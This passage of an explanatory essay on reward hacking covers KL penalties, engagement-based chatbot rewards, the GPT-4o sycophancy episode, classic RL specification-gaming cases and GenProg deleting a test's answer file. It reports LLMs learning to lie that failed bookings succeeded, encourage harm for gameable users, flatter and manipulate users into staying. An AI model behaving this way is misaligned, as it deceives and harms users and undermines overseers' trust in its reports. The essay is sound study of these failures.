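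The question reward is therefore not enough to ruin a chatbot. This fits the results of See and colleagues, whose bot was only slightly less engaging when it asked a question almost every time. The penalty seems to have kept the questions readable without ensuring that users wanted them. To measure the penalty's effect properly, we would need a bot trained offline on the question reward alone, without a penalty, and neither study included one.

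Among the single-reward bots of 2020, the best and the worst were both rewarded based only on their own text. The best, trained to avoid repetition, scored 15.48, and the worst, trained to sound positive, scored 12.05. With the penalty in place, scores depended heavily on which behaviour the designers rewarded, but none of the sixteen bots scored above its prior model.

### How much drift is too much?

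In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how results change as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then trained GPT-3 models to score well with the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

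$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The peak is at ln d = a/b − 1, and the score is back at its starting level when ln d = a/b. So if the fit holds that far out, training has undone all its gains by the time the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

A KL penalty didn't improve this curve. The true score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

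*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from human preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. This result, like the silent teacher, suggests that a tight limit on drift can favour simple exploits.

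### When errors have no practical limit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies then get an enormous average reward with almost no divergence from the prior model, while being no more useful than that model.

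Suppose the prior model produces a reply with an undeserved reward above x with probability 1/x³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion replies. A chatbot that gets them once in a thousand replies raises its average reward by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the prior model is only 0.02 nats. Its other replies can stay the same, so users gain nothing.

The question reward can't fail in this way because it never exceeds 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average of such a reward by at most 0.1. A reward with no upper limit can also be safe from this problem if higher values are exponentially rarer, which is probably true of the information flow reward from 2016.

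Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. The best they found was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of replies would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the true result. The 2022 experiments found a decline, which suggests that errors and quality are related in practice. They clearly are for the question reward, which is most inflated for the worst questions, such as one the bot has already asked ten times.

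### Do developers still use KL penalties?

Developers still typically use the penalty when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They have generally dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as maths, so that models can move further from their starting point, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Some keep it to make training more stable.

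There is evidence both for keeping the KL penalty and for removing it. *APO* (2025) found that a model for text and images learned to reason faster without the penalty but did worse on general tests. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept the penalty and argued that the case for removing it applies mainly to models that have had no fine-tuning on examples. In small experiments with rare rewards, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without a KL term. But that term compared the policy with a recent copy of itself, so it kept training stable without keeping the policy close to human language.

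Penalties in recent papers also tend to be much weaker than in 2019. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison is rough because rewards come on different scales. But in the example above, the bot asks a question almost every time even with a weight of 0.1.

None of those weights prevented gaming. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score well with an AI judge, and evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight, including zero.

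Ackermann and colleagues had more success in some of their tests. They trained small Qwen models on school maths problems, with either a rule-based reward or an AI judge, and then measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, rules | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, rules | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
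| 0.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AI judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

Without a KL penalty, training against the judge nearly destroyed the larger model's accuracy. Models fooled the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. The starting model is unlikely to produce such text, so the penalty discourages it. The penalty may have failed in the Llama experiment because the exploits there looked more like ordinary text, but this is a guess.

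With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight points. Part of that reward was for correct formatting, which is easier to produce than a correct answer. Without any constraint, the smaller model optimised too much for formatting. Penalising large training gradients instead gave better accuracy than the KL penalty in all four cases.

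*Scaling Up RL* also resets the reference from time to time, so that the penalty measures how far the policy has drifted from a recent version of itself. This gradually removes the tie to the original model. If the question bot with c = 2 reaches its optimum before each reset, its share of questions goes from 30 per cent to 41, then 54, then 66, and reaches 98 per cent after ten rounds. Ackermann and colleagues derive the general rule that the optimum after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty i times weaker. Yet when they trained four models to summarise Reddit posts, resets beat a fixed penalty for three and roughly tied for the fourth. Evidently, summaries can keep improving as the policy moves far from the starting model if the reward remains accurate there, but the question reward stops tracking quality long before every reply contains a question.

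## Are rewards that depend on the user's reaction safer?

A KL penalty limits how far a chatbot can go in pursuing a bad reward, but it doesn't improve the reward. The obvious alternative is to reward the bot for the user's reaction, since the bot can't type the user's laughter itself. Jaques and colleagues' single-reward bots provide a rough test of this idea, because within each study they differed only in their reward. The table gives their total ratings.

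| Reward used in training | Who controls it | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | User | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Words elicited | User | 13.70 | – |
| Shift to positive sentiment | User | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | Mostly user | 13.57 | – |
| Up and down votes | User | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User laughter | User | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similar meaning | Mostly bot | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Shared words | Mostly bot | – | 14.60 |
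| Questions | Bot | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Low repetition | Bot | – | 15.48 |
| Bot sentiment | Bot | – | 12.05 |

In 2019 the best bot was trained on a user-dependent reward for positive sentiment in the user's messages. But the question bot beat the bots trained on the other five user-dependent rewards, and in 2020 the bot trained to avoid repetition beat all the user-dependent ones. The 95 per cent intervals extend roughly 1.4 to 2.3 points either side of these totals, so either year's winner could have come first by chance. Still, there is no sign that user-dependent rewards are better as a class.

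Jaques and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that rewarding user sentiment gave the highest-quality bot. That bot led by 0.02 points on the single rating called "quality", but it did not have the highest total.

Users' reactions were a poor guide to what they thought of a bot. For each bot, the team calculated a standardised score for reactions such as positive sentiment and laughter. In 2020, one of the bots trained on all eight rewards scored 0.25 and the prior model scored −0.04, but users rated that bot well below the prior model. Among the bots trained on a single reward, the one trained to sound positive got the warmest reactions but the lowest rating.

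Politeness could explain this. In one published sample, a bot says "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best", and the user replies "oh thank you that's very sweet of you". Most people would return a kind remark, even from a dull conversation partner. A bot can therefore raise the user's sentiment fairly reliably by being cheerful, so this reward is more self-triggered than it looks.

### Why are users' reactions hard to learn from?

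Some user-dependent rewards had the opposite problem, because training on them barely worked. The 2019 bot trained to elicit words was very polite but wasn't the best at getting people to write more. The bot trained to elicit laughter became the most supportive and cheerful of the group. In 2020 the bot trained on votes scored lower on votes than six of the seven others. Jaques and colleagues blamed the failure to elicit words on the small amount of data, and the weak results of training on votes on how rare votes were.

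They describe user rewards as inherently harder to optimise than bot rewards. One reason is noise. Suppose the length of users' answers has a standard deviation of 10 words, mostly because some people type more than others, and one style of reply draws answers that average 1 word longer than another's. By the same calculation as for laughter, the bot needs about 800 examples of each style to tell them apart.

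Noise in users' reactions gives some protection, because a bot can't learn a trick whose effect is lost in the noise. But the noise hides the effect of good conversation just as well. A style that draws 3 extra words from the user stands out after about 90 examples, whether it is interesting or provokes an argument. The protection also weakens as the data grow, and with 6 million examples of each style, a difference of about 0.01 words would stand out.

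### Rewarding a companion app for keeping people talking

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, had data on that scale. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used 50 million partial conversations to train reward models. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message, and the reward model learned to predict this. For each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted reward.

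Under this rule, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, whatever the user's reason for leaving. If someone says they have to go to bed, a reply that gets them to stay for another message scores better than one that wishes them good night.

A reward model trained on 12 million replies raised the average length of conversations by 51 per cent compared with the same chatbot without one, and the largest increase the team reported was 70 per cent. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points. The chatbot's own parameters never changed. Picking the best of four replies can add at most ln 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64 nats, of KL divergence per reply. That is about half the divergence of the bot in the earlier example that asks a question every time, so a tight limit on drift would not have prevented the longer conversations.

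The team also compared three versions over thirty days. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the regenerate button, and the third combined this prediction with the first version's.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
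| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward for keeping people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users. The 12.6-point gap between the first two versions is about twice its uncertainty, so it is probably real. This pattern fits the earlier result that people talked longest to the bot they rated worst, which repeated one question. Returning users are a better sign of satisfaction than long conversations, but people also return to things that are bad for them, and we can't tell from either number whether that is happening.

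The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on a working paper, co-authored by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, which found that many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. These messages sometimes increased users' activity after the goodbye as much as 14-fold. Chai was one of the companies studied, and its 2023 reward would have favoured such messages, but the finding doesn't show that training on that reward produced them.

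*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined people who used chatbots heavily, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are only correlations, since someone already attached to a chatbot may both write romantically and stay longer. But a reward model trained on conversation length would give the romantic replies higher scores either way.

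### What does training on approval do?

A rating should be a better reward than conversation length, because the user at least expresses an opinion. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made replies with especially good ratings more likely and replies with especially bad ones less likely.

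The team built four settings in which honest or careful replies tend to get worse ratings:

- In therapy conversations, the user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and likes to be encouraged.
- In requests for advice, the user is undecided about a harmful action. If they go ahead they enjoy it at first, and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool fails where the user can't see it, and the user dislikes hearing about errors.
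- In political conversations, the user likes agreement.

The Llama model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. Sometimes it ignored the failure and asked the user for more details. Those questions were as empty as the ones from the 2019 bots, but the user couldn't tell, because only the model had seen the error.

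Few real users would approve of a therapist who encourages drug use. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning they gave good ratings to harmful replies. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users and appropriate ones to almost everyone else.

Suppose the gameable users approve only of harmful replies and the others only of good ones. A model that always gives good replies gets approval from 98 per cent of users, and one that always gives harmful replies gets it from 2 per cent. A model that can tell the groups apart gets approval from everyone, so training for approval favours treating them differently. The user descriptions made the groups fairly easy to tell apart, for example by hinting that someone was gullible, but the result also held when the descriptions gave no such hints.

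Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often worked better, but in the booking setting, where it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

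Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training. The model trained with 2 per cent gameable users scored no differently from the original model. This is unsurprising, because the tests contain few cues that would identify a gameable user.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the team wrote the instructions that determined what the simulated users liked. They acknowledge that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. The results show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do so or how strongly.

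### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real case followed a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

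The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This resembles what happens when one component dominates a sum of rewards, although OpenAI hasn't published the weights. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the new reward. The rating reward is therefore a likely cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

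Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. The users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user data. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test based on their ratings, and adding more users would make that test more precise without correcting the error.

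In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users come to regret trusting a flatterer, but not if they never find out that the advice was bad, or if they stay because they have become dependent on the chatbot.

### Do assistants end with questions because of a reward?

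Many assistants now end a reply with a question or an offer to do more. This may be another effect of the question reward, and there is some evidence that questions can earn approval or keep people talking.

In the experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions before an assistant responded were more satisfied and thought the response suited them better. But they spent less time checking it, wrote fewer follow-up requests, and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it violated one of the requirements. Training on satisfaction could therefore encourage an assistant to ask questions even when they make users more likely to miss its mistakes. Training for longer conversations might instead discourage questions, since these users wrote fewer follow-ups.

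*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared different kinds of questions in logs of real conversations. Curious questions tended to get longer and more exploratory answers than others, although the results varied between datasets. The comparison was observational, so the people who received curious questions may already have been more engaged.

Neither study shows why assistants ask. The most direct evidence is a test from March 2026, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. Users had complained that ChatGPT was ending its replies with teasers meant to make them ask for more, and some suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. The test put 864 general questions to eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation. An AI judge flagged three replies as containing teasers,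 but the tester read them and reclassified them, which left none. A question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website also produced none in another 450 attempts.

The teasers had also appeared in several ChatGPT models at about the same time and seemed to disappear from all of them together, so a change to the system prompt is the most likely cause. The evidence for this timing comes from social media posts, though. Training could still have made the models unusually likely to follow such a prompt.

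Without any system prompt, ordinary offers of further help, which can be useful, appeared in 6 per cent of replies from Gemini 3 Flash and 71 per cent from GPT-5.4 mini. This habit must come from the models' training, but the test can't show how much comes from imitating example replies and how much from reinforcement learning.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, count it as a violation if a chatbot uses any tactic to extend a conversation beyond what the user asked for. They tested 26 models for this and eight other kinds of undesirable social behaviour, using messages chosen because they had provoked such behaviour in older models. Overall violation rates varied widely, and Grok-4.7 had the lowest at 13.8 per cent. The three most frequent violations were failing to disclose being an AI, taking the place of human relationships, and flattery. A benchmark like this can't identify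 the reward that caused the behaviour it measures. No published evidence currently links the questions that assistants ask at the end of their replies to a particular reward.

### Which kind of gaming is easier to notice?

Rewards that depend on the user's reaction can be harder to game than a reward for asking questions, but the gaming can also be much harder to notice. Anyone who reads a few turns from the 2019 question bots can see that something is wrong. Users' ratings also exposed the problem, because they weren't part of the bots' reward. Once ratings become the reward, they are no longer an independent check. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated users became more satisfied as the model became more harmful.

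Reading transcripts is also less reliable. If a model misbehaves with only 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them. Even a reader who sees one of those conversations may miss the problem. For example, "Your flight is booked" looks like good service to anyone who can't see that the booking failed.

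## How does this compare with gaming in video games, robotics and exploration?

Agents were collecting rewards in pointless ways long before anyone rewarded a chatbot for question marks. Some early cases are easier to analyse than small talk because they have a clear goal, such as reaching a place or winning a race, and it is easy to check whether the agent achieved it.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

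Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent rarely reaches a distant goal by accident, so it learns almost nothing from a reward for arriving. A common remedy is shaping, which adds a reward to guide the agent towards the goal defined by the original reward. Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress towards the goal.

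In the first experiments, the agent gained reward by riding towards the goal but lost none by riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Suppose the bicycle earns 1 for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer during half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other half, so every lap earns 40. It earns 1,000 in 25 laps and can keep earning by continuing to circle.

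In later accounts, the bicycle often circles the goal instead. These include *ELLA* (2021), a paper on agents that follow instructions, and the widely used list *Specification Gaming Examples*. That version makes less sense, because an agent riding in a circle centred on the goal stays the same distance from it and earns nothing for progress.

### Extra rewards that cancel out over a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this problem. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives the extra reward

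$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. The potential works like height on a hill, since a walker who returns to the same spot has climbed exactly as far as they have descended.

With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a trip add up to

$$\left[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots + \left[\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\right] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

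The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the start and the end. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal, each lap earns 40 on the way toward the goal and loses 40 on the way back, for a total of zero. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 by any route.

Klassen gives an example with four places in a row and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The table compares a flat bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9.

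| Extra reward | One move forward | One move back | Forward and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus of 3 for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the flat bonus, the agent gains 1 each time it moves forward and back, so it earns the most reward by never reaching the goal. With potentials, an agent that has just started learning has just as much incentive to move forward, but it loses 2 each time it moves forward and back, the same as with no extra reward.

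When γ is below 1, an agent can still receive extra reward for going round a loop. For example, if γ is 0.99, a bicycle standing still 1,000 metres from the goal receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 on every step. Over an endless run, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 1,000 here, whatever the agent does. Standing still and riding to the goal therefore yield the same total, though with different timing, so the extra reward gives no reason to prefer either.

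Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the original reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. It won't do so in every environment, so a reward changed in one of these other ways may still work well.

A single condition on when a reward applies can stop its gains and losses from cancelling out. *OVRL-V2* (2023) examines a reward for agents that have to find the place shown in a photograph and stop there, facing the right way. One term rewarded them for turning towards the goal and penalised them for turning away, but only within a certain radius of the goal. An agent trained on this reward learned to enter and leave the zone repeatedly. It could turn towards the goal inside the zone, where this was rewarded, and turn away outside it, where there was no penalty. If it regained a quarter-turn on each visit,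 it would receive 1.57 each time, because the reward measured angles in radians. Another term rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and penalised it equally for moving away, so the extra trips added nothing to that term's total.

### Why a reward for every question does not cancel out

Suppose a bot asks two questions in a row. If the state records only whether the last reply was a question, the second question leaves it unchanged, so with γ = 1 a difference in potential would be zero, whereas the 2019 question term adds 0.157.

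The question term does not meet the theorem's conditions, even though a conversation gets longer with every turn and so, strictly speaking, the bot never returns to the same situation. We could define the potential as 0.157 times the number of questions so far, and each new question would then raise it by 0.157, exactly like the question term. But with γ = 1 the theorem also requires the potential to have the same value at the end of every conversation. A bot that asked ten questions would therefore have to gain 1.57 and then lose 1.57 when the conversation ended, and the 2019 reward never subtracts that amount.

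A potential-based question reward would be safe but useless to its designers, because it would leave the best policy unchanged and they wanted a bot that asks more questions. Shaping of this kind can speed up learning when another reward already measures the goal, but no term in the 2019 sum directly measured whether a conversation was good.

Some rewards for questions do cancel out this way. In the picture-guessing game that Murahari and colleagues studied, the bot's reward each round was how much the error in its guess fell. Over the whole game, these rewards add up to the starting error minus the final error. If the guess got worse in one round and recovered in the next, the bot would gain nothing overall.

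### The soccer player that kept touching the ball

Soccer has the same difficulty as the bicycle task, because a beginner hardly ever scores. One robot therefore got a reward for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it as fast as possible, according to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits the story to Ng and colleagues. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the loop as switching between touching the ball and not touching it. A reward based on the difference in potential would subtract as much when the robot lost contact as it added when the robot made contact. The story is an anecdote, so it shows how the loop works but not how often designers run into it.

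A published system from the same period rewarded contact with the ball more carefully. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) entered a team in RoboCup's simulated league. They used genetic programming, which recombines and alters the programs that score best. In a longer account of the scoring rules, they explain that a player got credit for kicking only if it saw the ball roll a minimum distance, just out of kicking range, so a player that vibrated against the ball would have earned nothing.

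The credit for kicking was also capped, so that over a whole game it could change a player's score by at most 0.01, while a goal was worth 1. The credit helped to rank teams that couldn't yet score, but made practically no difference once they could. The team finished in the middle of the table, with a win, a draw and a loss.

Keeping a reward small gives much less protection against gaming when its total has no limit. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes agents trained to play a team game on roller skates, with a reward of 2 for each point they scored. To encourage skating on the walls, the developers also gave the ball carrier up to 0.003 for being high on the wall. The agents stopped playing and skated on the wall. If the reward came at every step and the discount factor were 0.99, skating at the top forever would be worth 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3,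 more than a single point scored 190 steps later.

### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a motorboat racing game. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for moving along it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described using the game to test learning algorithms. They had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

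Their agent found a lagoon away from the main course where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets. It timed each lap to arrive just as the targets reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

The points were part of the game, not a shaping reward that someone had added. They probably worked well enough for people, who see a race and want to finish it. But an agent can hit the targets without racing, just as a bot can ask questions without paying attention.

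A penalty for straying from human behaviour would probably have worked better on the boat than on the chatbots. Few people circle in a lagoon when they play a racing game, so the penalty would be large, but people often ask questions in conversation, so the penalty for asking them would be smaller.

### Goals that an agent can reach only occasionally

The finish line is also at a disadvantage to the targets because a boat can cross it only once per race. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse this in a world with three states: a starting point, an intermediate step and a goal. The intermediate step has a true reward of −1, so it is worth visiting only on the way to the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the starting point, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can move on.

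Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate step a reward of 5 because it leads somewhere good. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that stays at the intermediate step earns 5 per step. That agent's true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world.

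Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens even if the designer only slightly confuses what is good in itself with what leads to something good, provided the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers only this small world, though they expect similar problems wherever the goal is hard to revisit and the means are easy to repeat. Conversations can have both features, since it may take many turns for the user to feel understood, but the bot can ask a question every turn.

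### Curiosity and the noisy television

Exploration bonuses, which an agent generates for itself, are another remedy for rare rewards. Designers use them to make the agent look around, for example in a maze with a single reward at the far end.

One kind of exploration bonus rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict. The reward is the observation's surprise, −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the agent gave it. The classic objection is the "noisy TV", a television in a maze that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. With 16 equally likely pictures, the agent earns 4 bits for every press, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. If it opens a door that hides one of 1,024 equally likely rooms, it earns 10 bits, but only the first time. The agent therefore earns more from three presses than from the door, and it can keep pressing.

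The agent can trigger this reward itself, just as a chatbot can trigger the question reward. The agent can always get an unpredictable picture, though it doesn't choose which one. Its reward in front of the television doesn't depend on the rest of the maze.

Another version counts how often the agent has seen each observation and gives a smaller bonus for familiar ones. A common formula gives 1/√n the nth time an observation appears, so the bonus falls from 1 to 0.71 to 0.58. This improves on a flat reward. If the question term had used the same formula for identical questions, the hundredth repetition would have earned a tenth as much as the first. But the total still grows without limit, and an agent can slow the decline by switching between several observations.

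### An agent that never inspects the alarm

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment in which the best policy for a count bonus misses the one thing worth finding out, which is whether an alarm will ever ring. The alarm rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Play keeps on the display, which responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours, but never reveals whether the alarm will ring. In both modes, the agent will notice the alarm if it rings.

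The agent knows from the start how the display works, including the odds of each colour, so it can learn nothing by watching. It could even simulate the display itself. But if the agent chooses play, it can't be certain that the alarm will never ring, however long the silence lasts.

The agent can receive four possible observations, numbered 0 to 3. After an inspection it almost always sees 0, and the bonus for 0 keeps shrinking. In play mode it can spread its observations over several numbers. By a rough calculation from the rules, an agent that inspects earns about 15 over 64 steps, while one that chooses play and always presses the same button earns about 23.

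Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. The same is true of the surprise reward at every discount factor between 0 and 1. They also tested "empowerment", a reward for how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes next. The agent also keeps the display on to earn this reward, because pressing different buttons changes the digit.

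Rewards for learning work better here. Information gain measures how much the agent's uncertainty about the world falls, and an agent that maximizes it inspects the alarm at every discount factor between 0 and 1. But not every reward for a change in beliefs is safe. In another example, the world has four hidden bits, with 16 equally likely combinations. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth.

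One of the rewards adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities. If there are 16 equally likely answers, learning the correct one in a single step raises its probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to zero, which earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning a single bit doubles half of the remaining probabilities and lowers the rest to zero, which earns 1. Learning three bits one at a time therefore earns 3, so the agent prefers this to learning the full answer at once, even though it ends up knowing less. Information gain, by contrast, is 4 bits for the full answer and 3 for the partial one, however many steps the learning takes. A bot rewarded for changes in its probabilities might spread its questions over many turns and still not find out what it needs to know.

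These results are about the best possible policies, and a real learning algorithm might not find them. The environments are also artificial, with a choice at the start that the agent can't undo. An agent that could return to the inspection later would lose less by watching the display first. However, the proofs rule out the common hope that a better learner would eventually lose interest in a noisy television, because the ideal agent for the surprise reward already understands the display perfectly and still keeps it on.

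### How similar are these cases to the question reward?

The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most.

| Case | What earns the reward | Can the agent repeat it? | Cost to the agent | Skill needed | How visible is the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question bot | A question word and a question mark | Yes, on every turn | A few words of the reply | Almost none | Obvious within a few turns |
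| Bicycle | Getting closer to the goal | Yes, on every lap | Time and the risk of falling | Balancing and steering | Obvious from the route |
| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Yes, as fast as it can move | Time for real play | Reaching the ball | Obvious to a spectator |
| Boat | Hitting targets | Yes, when they reappear | Collisions, fires and the race itself | Steering and good timing | Obvious on video, hidden in the score |
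| Navigation agent | Turning towards the goal inside a zone | Yes, on every visit | Extra steps | Finding the zone | Obvious from the route |
| Noisy TV | Unpredictable pictures | Yes, without any decline | Time for the rest of the maze | Pressing a button | Obvious to anyone watching |
| Alarm with a count bonus | Observations it has seldom seen | Yes, for a shrinking bonus | Its only chance to inspect | Pressing a button | Hard to see, since the agent looks busy |

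All of these cases involve repetition, and they differ most in how much the agent has to learn before it can exploit the reward. The bicycle agent had to learn to stay upright and the boat agent had to learn to time its laps, and a designer could reuse these skills after correcting the reward. A chatbot that starts from a language model can already write "what?", so the question reward is closer to the noisy television, which takes little learning to exploit. We should therefore expect the gaming to appear early in training.

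Most of the failures in the table are easy to see, partly because people report the failures they notice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, with examples from reinforcement learning and modern language models. It concludes that such behaviour is commonplace. The accounts support this in that the behaviour occurs in many fields, but we can't use a collection of surprising cases to estimate what share of rewards go wrong or how many failures nobody noticed.

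### Collecting a bad reward and tampering with a good one

In all these cases, the program calculated the reward as its designers had written it. The game counted the targets correctly, and the chatbot's replies did contain question marks. An agent can also score well by interfering with the calculation itself, which researchers call reward tampering.

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes two cases from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by trying out changes and keeping those that pass a test. In one case, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the test checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program output an empty list, which counts as being in order. In the other, the test compared the program's output with correct answers stored in a file. GenProg deleted the file and made the program output nothing, so the test found no difference.

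The empty list passed a badly written test, which should also have checked that the output contained the original items. The test in the other task was reasonable, but GenProg got around it by deleting the answers.

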